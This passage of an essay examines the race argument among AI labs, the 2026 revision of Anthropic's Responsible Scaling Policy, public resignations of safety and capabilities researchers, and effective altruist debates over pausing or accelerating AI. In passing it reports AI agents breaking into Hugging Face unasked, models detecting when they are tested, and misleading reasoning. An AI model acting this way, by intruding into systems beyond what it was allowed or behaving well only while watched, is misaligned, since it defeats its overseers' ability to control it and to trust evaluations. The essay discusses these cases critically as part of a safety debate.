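The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that Anthropic encourages others to improve their safety practices, but says it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Since he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, he doesn't believe the safety improvements make up for the racing.

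Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AI killing everyone is 12 percent if a careful lab leads and 15 percent if its rival does. By competing, the careful lab raises its chance of leading by 20 percentage points, which lowers the overall risk by 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 percentage points. If the extra competition adds more than 0.6 points of risk, by leaving everybody less time to work on safety, the careful lab should have stayed out. But if the rival is so reckless that the risk is 40 percent when it leads, competing lowers the risk by 5.6 points, so the careful lab can speed up development a good deal and still reduce the overall risk.

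### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of how the race argument affects a company's promises. The 2023 version required stricter safeguards if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help somebody make a biological weapon, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't provide the safeguards in time.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an escape clause. At first it covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in 2024, extended it to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. But many people took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

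Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the general promise with narrower ones, mainly about models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-class research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
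| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy, but it follows from the other two and describes the situation the race argument is about. In a revision that April, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it may still choose to pause.

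Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that clear danger levels would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was hard to tell when a model had reached one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory study didn't show that the risk was high. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast the technology advanced.

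Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's staff knew that if they declared a model too dangerous, the company might have to stop, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models weren't that dangerous yet, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision. This is a serious problem with any promise to stop, because the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous work for the company that would have to stop.

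Karnofsky also rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the labs would be better off slowing down together but each loses by slowing down alone. He thinks some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. It matters more whether these companies would prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. If they would, an agreement that labs can verify might work. Otherwise, only a law could stop them, and Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for one.

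They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a convincing warning to governments, and a published report saying that the risk is high won't have the same effect. They still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause and they prefer a company to be honest about that. They also liked its new commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. These reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts".

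I would not call the old promise worthless, but its escape clause already covered the case that mattered most.

More troubling, the new policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must stop if a careless rival is close behind. If AI became twice as dangerous for everyone, the argument for staying ahead of rivals would be at least as strong.

Anthropic did hold back in November 2026, though rivals were close behind and apparently no rule required it to. It delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models. But it does much less alone than it wants everyone to do together. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days.

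## Why some people leave, and what they say about the systems they built

Some people find reasons like these good enough for years and then change their minds. Most people who leave an AI lab never explain why in public, but the six in this table did, in letters, essays or posts.

| Who left, and when | Work | Stated reason | What they asked for | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Policy research and forecasting | No confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly near AGI | Freedom for employees to warn the public | Risked about $1.7 million in shares, which OpenAI later promised not to take |
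| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety (led the superalignment team) | OpenAI put products before safety | That OpenAI put safety first | A senior post, though he soon had another at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety (led safeguards research) | Constant pressure to set values aside | No particular policy | A senior post |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Research on how OpenAI built and priced its models | Advertising in ChatGPT | Independent control over the use of chats, or another way to fund free access | Her job; any loss of shares is unknown |
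| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Capabilities (pretraining) | Companies in a race can't be careful enough | Agreements to slow down, perhaps a temporary ban | All his Anthropic shares |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, about August 2026 | Capabilities (reinforcement learning, then research infrastructure) | Anthropic may be making the world worse | A method of pacing that all the labs share | Probably some unvested shares |

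Both capabilities researchers wanted limits on the whole industry, while neither Leike nor Sharma asked for any change in the law. This is weak evidence that builders favour tougher policies than safety staff do, because the sample is only six people, and Coxon and Zarkesh left after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when it had become much more respectable to ask for a slowdown.

### OpenAI in 2024

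Leike ran the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both announced in the same week of May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever didn't mention the team's troubles in his farewell, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. A month later he founded a company to build safe superintelligence.

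Leike went to Anthropic to continue much the same research, while Kokotajlo didn't move to another lab. Leike's complaint was about OpenAI's priorities, so a more careful employer could resolve it.

Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, which barred people from criticising the company or disclosing the agreement itself. Those who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their shares. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales where staff could cash in shares, which matters a great deal when a company isn't on the stock market. Kokotajlo's shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

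After Vox reported on these terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to cancel shares, although his signature was on company documents that contained it. OpenAI then released former employees from their promises not to disparage it, except where it had made the same promise to them. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. That July, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company would stop using them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern.

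### Values and advertising

Sharma spent two years at Anthropic. In his resignation letter, reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said he was proud of his work there, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). But he also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society generally. He wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

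He gave no examples. He had written two internal documents on the subject, one of them about strengthening the company's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he had seen a serious lapse or an ordinary argument about deadlines. He didn't ask governments or other companies to do anything. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry.

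Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, in an essay for the New York Times. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her main argument, that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, and that a company selling advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She had joined to help OpenAI get ahead of the problems it would create, and came to think it had stopped asking the questions she cared about.

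She didn't think all advertising was wrong. In her essay, she suggested that large business customers could pay for everyone else's free access, or that an independent body could have binding power over how OpenAI uses people's chats. Altman defends advertising because it pays for free access, which helps people who can't afford a subscription. Her first suggestion would keep that benefit, if businesses were willing to pay.

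Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published rules, but worried that later ones would not, once the company depended on the money. Coxon's worry seven months later had the same form but was about extinction.

### Coxon's three years of pretraining

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, and specialised in pretraining. Will DePue, a former colleague, describes pretraining as "building the brain", which others then train to behave. DePue remembers Coxon as a normal researcher, no more vocal about safety than most.

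A friend had tried to persuade Coxon to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team left, but assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they ever had to. Many builders presumably assume the same, which lets them worry about superintelligence without changing their work.

In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He announced his resignation four months later, on the evening of Tuesday 8 September (some reports give the date as Monday).

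In his posts, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them but were racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He had much longer experience of OpenAI than of Anthropic, and presumably knew the pretraining teams best at both. There are certainly exceptions at OpenAI. Common Dreams quotes Jason Wolfe, a researcher there, who called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the possible bad outcomes.

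Coxon thinks Anthropic's version of the race argument is a reckless bet. He argues that trying to solve alignment at great speed makes sense only if one is extraordinarily confident that there is no better option, and he doesn't think a private company should make that decision for everybody. He thinks agreements between American labs are a better option, and that the attack on Hugging Face made them more realistic. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he says might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

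He didn't accuse Anthropic of misconduct. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He also found its safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his first interview, with the Wall Street Journal. But he believed that companies racing each other would inevitably compromise on safety, perhaps by skipping steps in the oversight of their models, and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

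The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause, as the prediction would suggest, but in November it delayed its next training run even though rivals were close behind, which fits less well.

Some of his concern came from things he had seen. He told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. A model that can detect a test may behave well only during tests, so staff can't conclude much from a good result. This problem would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, though a company rushing to compete has less time to solve it.

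Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He therefore gained nothing from making the company's technology sound impressive before its share offering, which is a good answer to the claim that talk of extinction is a marketing trick. He still owns shares in OpenAI, however. Giving up money is evidence that he believed what he said, but people are often wrong about things they sincerely believe.

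### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger and Marks were in a more awkward position than Coxon because they agreed with much of what he said but still worked at Anthropic. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Hubinger's admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger also said that the company was trying its best and, according to Common Dreams, that the risk from present models was low.

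According to Nolan, Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". He cited as evidence the break-ins that models had carried out that summer without being asked.

Hubinger called Coxon "correct" and agreed that people at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but he didn't endorse everything Coxon wrote. Coxon had also said that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger thinks his employer is trying its best, so he probably doesn't agree with that, at least not without qualification. Coxon said his colleagues feared a catastrophe by the end of the decade, so within about three years, while Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers ten years.

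Stanciuc suggests that Coxon found the race argument too weak to justify staying, while Hubinger found it strong enough. That may be right, but their jobs also differ. Coxon's work made models more capable. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would have one fewer person trying to make them safe. It could therefore be reasonable for a pretraining researcher to leave while an alignment researcher stays, even if they agree on how great the danger is.

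Some safety researchers who share their fears have left anyway. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026. He wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that it had been his "day job to think about how to stop that". Joe Benton, who had been on Coxon's Mathematical Olympiad team, left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Benton evidently thought he could do more good outside a lab, or at least be happier.

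### Zarkesh and the distrust of rivals

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for other researchers. About three months after leaving, he explained his decision in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), writing that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

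He thinks Anthropic's good intentions are part of the problem. If its staff believe their company is the one most likely to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify compromises that keep it there. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, and then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually, by his account, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable.

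He also describes an unhealthy incentive for Anthropic, and for employees who think of themselves as altruists, to go on thinking badly of OpenAI. The company justifies its racing largely by distrusting the other racers, so its case gets weaker whenever a rival turns out to be trustworthy. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

People had some reason to distrust OpenAI, even if that distrust was also convenient, because of how it treated its superalignment team and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Zarkesh now thinks he was "far too cynical" about Altman, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). He changed his mind after hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, which may have corrected a bias. He may also have gained a new one, because someone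 who has quit a very good job has a reason to believe the company was wrong.

He says Anthropic has sped up the race in three ways. It has advanced the frontier, pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and helped China through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The first two apply to any leading lab. The third is particularly awkward for Anthropic because it justifies much of its work by the need to stay ahead of China.

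Zarkesh wants the labs to agree on a way to pace development. He praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Labs normally guard these numbers because they reveal how fast pretraining is improving. In principle, labs could agree to limit how quickly the numbers fall.

He concedes that this would be a crude speed limit. A model's loss after pretraining is only a rough guide to the harm it can do, because later training and safety filters also matter. A lab could presumably keep to the limit and still make its models much more dangerous through reinforcement learning. OpenAI may also prefer this measure because the company would do well under it. Zarkesh argues that every possible measure will have such faults, so a company that distrusts its rivals will always find a respectable reason to refuse.

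He is most critical of Amodei on this point, and thinks Amodei dismissed OpenAI's disclosure too lightly. He wrote that it is hard to lead people by example once you have alienated them. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other. He credits Anthropic for its recent delay, for using outside evaluators and for moving researchers to safety.

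### Different doubts, different policies

The people who left, and the two who agreed with Coxon and stayed, have at least four kinds of doubt between them, and no single policy would satisfy them all.

| Doubt | Who has expressed it | What could answer it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to control the systems | Hubinger, Marks, Turner | A halt that lasts until researchers can align stronger models | An honest and careful company |
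| The company won't act on what it knows | Leike, Kokotajlo, Sharma | Outside audits, legal duties, protection for employees who speak | More research that managers can ignore |
| The product harms its users | Hitzig | Rules on privacy and advertising | A pause in training stronger models |
| The race makes care impossible | Coxon, Zarkesh | Limits that apply to every leading lab | A pause by one lab |

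The third column lists the policies that seem to follow from each doubt. Not all the people named have asked for these policies, and several have more than one doubt. Coxon, for instance, also thinks the systems are hard to control.

Imagining a lab with perfectly conscientious managers shows how these objections differ. Leike would have had much less to complain about there, and perhaps Hitzig would too. If that lab were also the only one in the world, Coxon's main objection would disappear. Hubinger's problem would remain in both cases, because even conscientious managers don't know how to align a superintelligence.

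People who want a "pause" can disagree in a similar way about what it should involve. Someone who thinks nobody can control the systems would need it to last until researchers find a way, which could take decades. Someone who mainly fears the race could accept steady progress at a lower speed, provided everyone kept to it. Neither approach would solve Hitzig's problem, since a company can sell advertising in the chatbot it already has.

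Coxon and Zarkesh both blame the race but would try to end it in different ways. Zarkesh thinks distrust between the labs keeps it going. If so, better relations between two chief executives, Amodei and Altman, could help a lot. Reporter.gr reports that Coxon doubts any company can develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If the race is about money and China, a close friendship between Amodei and Altman might not slow it much.

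Some remedies for one problem might make another worse. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies because he was worried about how much power the labs were concentrating in a few hands, according to Common Dreams. An agreement among the leading labs to control the speed of development could make them even more powerful, especially if they also decided who could join. Coxon and Schwarz could both support a public regulator, but a private deal between OpenAI and Anthropic would help with Coxon's worry while making Schwarz's worse.

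### People who leave without explaining

Public resignations are a poor guide to how common these doubts are, because so many people leave quietly. By SignalFire's figures, about a fifth of Anthropic's early recruits left within two years, yet the company had largely avoided public rebukes like Coxon's until 2026. Zarkesh said nothing publicly for three months after he left, so a count of worried ex-employees made in October would not have included him.

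People who leave quietly aren't necessarily unhappy. VKTR's *A World in Peril* reports that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left Anthropic around the beginning of 2026 to "start something new". Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, went to OpenAI to lead its preparations for dangerous capabilities. Leike had moved in the opposite direction. Neither move by itself shows which company the man thought was safer, since people also change jobs for a better title or a shorter commute.

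Contracts keep some doubts out of public view. Until 2024, OpenAI used non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret, so the silence of people who left before then is hardly any evidence that they were content. Most of those promises are now void, but confidentiality agreements remain. These let people give an opinion but not disclose the documents that would support it. Sharma could write that there was pressure at Anthropic, but readers had to take his word for it. This may be one reason why so many resignation letters express alarm but give few details.

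Shares can make leaving expensive. An engineer promised $4 million in shares, earned evenly over four years, would lose about $83,000 for each month she left early. The shares she had already earned would also give her a reason to keep any letter about the company polite, since a frightening one could lower their price. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to protect, which makes him a more credible critic of the company but also an unusual one.

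### What the press picks up

The public learns about resignations mostly from headlines, and the press prefers alarming ones. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. Global News reported that these crises ranged from bioterrorism to sycophancy, chatbots' habit of flattering users. But Sharma didn't list the crises in his letter, and he mentioned bioterrorism and sycophancy as two of the problems he was glad to have worked on.

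Journalists also joined separate events into one story. The day after Sharma's announcement, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy page and published a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* describes how people connected these events to the announcement, although nobody had shown a link. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) grouped at least four departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week, and summarised them as key safety people leaving over ethical concerns. That summary fits Sharma reasonably well but is misleading about Hitzig, who objected to advertising.

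Coverage of Coxon had the same faults. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, a label he rejects because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. Fortune wrote in the headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) that he had spent three years at the lab, though he spent most of that time at OpenAI. His posts got over 115 million views. He said in later interviews that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but those interviews surely reached far fewer people.

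Critics think his fame was arranged. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, points out that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that people at AI safety groups were among the first to share his posts. It also repeats a complaint by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, that Coxon disclosed nothing and only made a forecast. Coxon's own account is fairly similar. He told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread the word.

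Sacks is right that it was a forecast. But people often brief a newspaper before an announcement, and having well-connected friends doesn't make a forecast wrong. Coxon's friends help explain why he became famous while Benton, who left the same company two weeks earlier with much the same fear, did not. So the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

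## Effective altruists on regulating AI and on building it

Effective altruists mostly agree about aims, yet some of them campaign to stop frontier AI, and others found companies to speed it up.

Four people represent most of the range of views. Holly Elmore, who once organised effective altruists at Harvard, runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, has argued for strict security rules that labs could follow while continuing to build. Holden Karnofsky helped to found Coefficient Giving and then joined Anthropic, where people who want a careful lab in the lead usually go. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, because he thinks too many people would die if AI were delayed.

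### The case for slowing down

For years, people who feared extinction from AI hardly discussed trying to slow its development. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that they would happily try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI but thought it hopeless to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

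Many of the measures she had in mind are fairly dull, such as researchers declining to work on capabilities, labs agreeing in advance when to stop, and governments limiting the supply of chips. She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power, because of worries about safety or ethics.

One of her examples, American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, supports the other side equally well. The ban shows that a government can stop a useful technology for decades. But the strep A bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year, and if an earlier vaccine would have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay led to 50,000 deaths. Barnett fears the same kind of loss from caution about AI.

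Her best argument is about arms races. In her model of an ordinary one, building weapons costs each player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. It always pays to build. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything they have, which is 10 units each. Your average results are:

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival builds |
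|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each side's best choice is now to do whatever its rival does. If each can be confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to build.

This depends on the numbers, which Grace made up. Let p be the chance that building causes the disaster, and L what each player loses if it does. Building alone gains 10 units if there is no disaster, loses L if there is, and loses 1 unit either way, so it is worthwhile only if 10(1 − p) − pL − 1 is above zero, or p < 9 / (10 + L). With Grace's L of 10, the risk must be below 45 percent. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing to a rival, L is 100, and the risk must be below about 8 percent. Someone with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent should then hold back if the rival does.

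If the rival is already building, though, joining in is the better choice at any risk below 90 percent, however bad extinction is, because the disaster may happen anyway and joining avoids defeat if it doesn't. This assumes that a second builder adds no risk, but a race could make both sides hurry. With L at 100 and a risk of 10 percent, joining becomes the worse choice if this adds more than 8 percentage points to the risk. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about racing if they differ on how much worse extinction is than a Chinese victory, or on how much a race adds to the risk.

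Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one case, the rival does no safety work, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and safety work is half as useful to the rival as to the side that did it. That side's best choice is to put all its effort into safety and let the rival win. If the risk falls in proportion to safety work, this halves the chance of doom to 3.5 percent, while racing leaves it at 7 percent whoever wins. A friend of Grace's objected that the rival might have much worse values, or might ignore the research. Letting the rival win would not reduce the risk if it ignored the research completely.

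### The pause debate of 2023

In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling on labs to pause the training of AI systems. *AI Pause Debate Week* calls the letter unlikely to succeed but says it drew attention to slowing AI down. That September, Ben West organised a debate about whether to push for a pause on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The participants, listed in West's *Debate series* (2023), spoke only for themselves. They included Elmore, Barnett (then at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI), several safety researchers and an anonymous researcher from a major lab.

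Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, was among those who favoured a pause. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he wrote that "a pause on large training runs is needed" and that it should come through an agreement among countries and international companies. This is very different from asking one careful lab to stop by itself.

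In the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, Elmore argued for taking AI safety to the general public. People in AI safety had mostly tried to persuade researchers and company leaders, an approach that gives advocates a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. A public campaign for a pause is likely to damage those relationships. Grace had already answered one version of this worry, arguing that asking AI researchers to be careful doesn't betray them, because many of them say they see a serious risk of extinction.

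Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Researchers learn to align AI partly by working with capable models, so they would have less to learn from if the models stopped improving. Development might also move to less careful countries. The first objection is weaker against a short pause, since researchers could keep learning from existing models, which they hadn't come close to understanding. Barnett worried that a pause, once established, might never end.

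Thomas Larsen, then at the Center for AI Policy, proposed a concrete policy, and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The debate did not produce a consensus, and West had not expected it to. Less than two years later, Barnett was running a company that Elmore considered a betrayal.

### Rules now, or a careful lab in front

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, replied to Grace's essay that the people she hoped to persuade mostly did not want to stop. He thought most AI companies and their employees gave little weight to the risk. Even at the few labs that spent more on safety, the staff with the most power seemed very keen to race, at least until they were close to catastrophe or governments agreed to slow down. He therefore thought it better to ask for things the companies might grant, such as outside testing of their models and research that could show the danger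 more convincingly.

This was good advice about tactics, but it rested on his impression of lab staff soon after ChatGPT came out. The letter that lab employees signed in July 2026 suggests that asking for a slowdown had become more realistic. Testing also works best as a first step, because if the tests showed that a model was dangerous, somebody would still need the power to stop it.

Greenblatt's argument for regulation doesn't require alignment to be difficult, and even someone who thinks extinction is a silly worry could accept it. In April 2024, he wrote in the thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that there was about a 3 percent chance that somebody would create an AI that year capable of speeding up AI research tenfold. He thought it would be extremely bad for the United States if a foreign state stole such a system, and that this alone justified rules requiring very strong security.

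Barnett trusts regulators much less. He thinks governments usually restrict new technologies too much, and he found it hard to name one that is clearly under-regulated today. Greenblatt suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them. These are good counterexamples because a single escaped germ could kill far more people than most industrial accidents. Barnett may be right about products that harm a few people at a time, but his view may still be a poor guide to regulating AI.

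Shulman also set out the case for having a careful lab in the lead. He presented it as a reason builders could credibly give, but didn't say that it persuaded him. The argument is that a company with a strong safety team that stays at the frontier will have money, expertise and influence when they matter most, while people who don't take part may have very little of these. Karnofsky's move from giving grants to working at Anthropic makes sense on this view, provided the company doesn't speed up its rivals too much.

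### Why Barnett wants to go faster

Barnett (2026) begins *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that extinction matters more than almost anything else. If humanity survives, it may spread through space and eventually include more than 10²³ people. The billions who would benefit from faster technology hardly count by comparison, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay.

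Barnett replies that this fits an asteroid much better than AI. An asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth for good. AIs that killed everyone would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but they would presumably go on to build a civilisation of their own. He thinks such AIs could well be conscious, and that preferring human values to theirs is arbitrary.

A reader can accept all of this and still prefer a future with people in it. One commenter pointed out that people's values don't disappear when they die, and that he would still care whether the AIs' descendants suffered horribly. Barnett answers that a delay would have to permanently improve the far future, and that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. But if the far future is that unpredictable, we can't count on AIs to make it good either.

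He therefore compares deaths among people alive today. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a decade's delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during that decade.

That figure looks too high, since roughly 600 million people die in a decade from all causes at the present rate. But his conclusion still holds. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. So if only living people count, delaying AI by a decade to reduce the risk by one point would do more harm than good as long as faster AI would have prevented more than about 13 percent of the 600 million deaths. Delaying it by a year to reduce the risk by ten points is clearly worthwhile, since that would save 800 million lives on average and lose at most 60 million.

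The arithmetic alone can't settle much, because most people who want a pause think it would reduce the risk by far more than one point per decade. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. A commenter pointed out that this is an odd argument for acceleration, because faster change gives people less time to adapt. An accident with a superintelligent AI might also leave nobody to fix the fault.

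Barnett wrote in January 2026 that he saw no empirical basis for thinking that AI models' good behaviour was an act. That claim has become harder to defend since the break-ins of that summer and the insiders' reports of misleading reasoning. Neither proves that models are secretly plotting against people, but there is now more than the "bare logical possibility" of deception he described.

He also has a technical reason for optimism. Judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people should be able to check an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, train it to behave well, and then use it to check the next one. Greenblatt replied that if this worked, people could start with GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and supervise GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. Researchers had tried a chain like this, and he said it helped with chess puzzles but not with the reward models used to train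 ChatGPT. He conceded that it might work if every model in the chain reasoned carefully about what people would want if they knew more, but he didn't think GPT-4 was good enough for this.

Another commenter suggested getting the cures from specialised systems such as AlphaFold while slowing the development of general ones. Barnett thinks this would do much less for health. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given everyone MRI scanners, because the scanners also required new industries, including large liquid helium plants. AI that can do all kinds of work could build such industries, though he concedes that the same ability makes it dangerous.

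### Mechanize

In April 2025 Barnett and two colleagues from Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu (who had co-founded Epoch in 2022) and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that planned to build tests, training data and simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise jobs through reinforcement learning. The founders thought current models were too unreliable, and too bad at carrying out long plans, to do most people's work. They hoped this kind of practice would fix that. They wanted to automate the entire economy as soon as possible.

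Besiroglu and Erdil thought that AI able to do everything people can do was probably at least 20 years away. They doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself, but expected automation to eventually make the economy double every year or two. Barnett said that most of AI's value would come from broad automation rather than from Amodei's "geniuses in a datacenter". On these assumptions, starting early looks much less dangerous, because society has decades to learn.

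Zvi concluded in *You Better Mechanize* that anyone with the beliefs of Mechanize's founders would naturally start such a company. He thinks those beliefs are wrong, especially the beliefs that AGI is far away and that accelerating it won't make the problems harder. By 2026 AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which supports his view that AGI is closer than the founders believe.

Many effective altruists were angry. Fortune quotes Elmore's reply to Besiroglu's announcement: "You are a traitor." Critics complained that the founders were speeding up a dangerous technology, and that they had built their skills and reputations at Epoch with money from funders who worry about AI.

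The complaint about betrayal is weak in Barnett's case. For more than two years he had argued against slowing AI down, and in February 2025 he wrote a Forum post challenging the standard case for delay. Epoch's funders received the research on AI trends that they had paid for. Barnett denied that any of their money had gone into Mechanize, and said the company did not plan to "meaningfully" use tests or data from his earlier jobs. One critic thought that word left him a lot of room to use them.

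A better objection is that Mechanize will make funders more reluctant to support people who doubt that AI is dangerous. That would be a loss, because a forecasting group whose members all share the funder's fears is less likely to notice if those fears are exaggerated. But the hostile reaction to Mechanize could do the same harm by discouraging sceptics from speaking up.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he is still an effective altruist "in the senses that matter". He believes in using evidence, working on the biggest problems first, and giving moral weight to foreigners and animals. He thinks slowing AI has become a "sacred" value for the movement, and compares the attacks on him to cult behaviour. Several people who disagreed with him about AI defended his right to call himself an effective altruist. Another replied that a debate stops being academic when one side founds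 a company.

### What would change their minds

The four positions differ on at least five questions. The table gives the answers that would most naturally lead to each position, though few people agree with every answer in a column.

| Question | Stop or pause | Regulate and test | Help a careful lab | Build faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is disaster? | Likely enough that nobody should build yet | Uncertain, so labs must test | Serious, but lower if a careful lab leads | Very unlikely |
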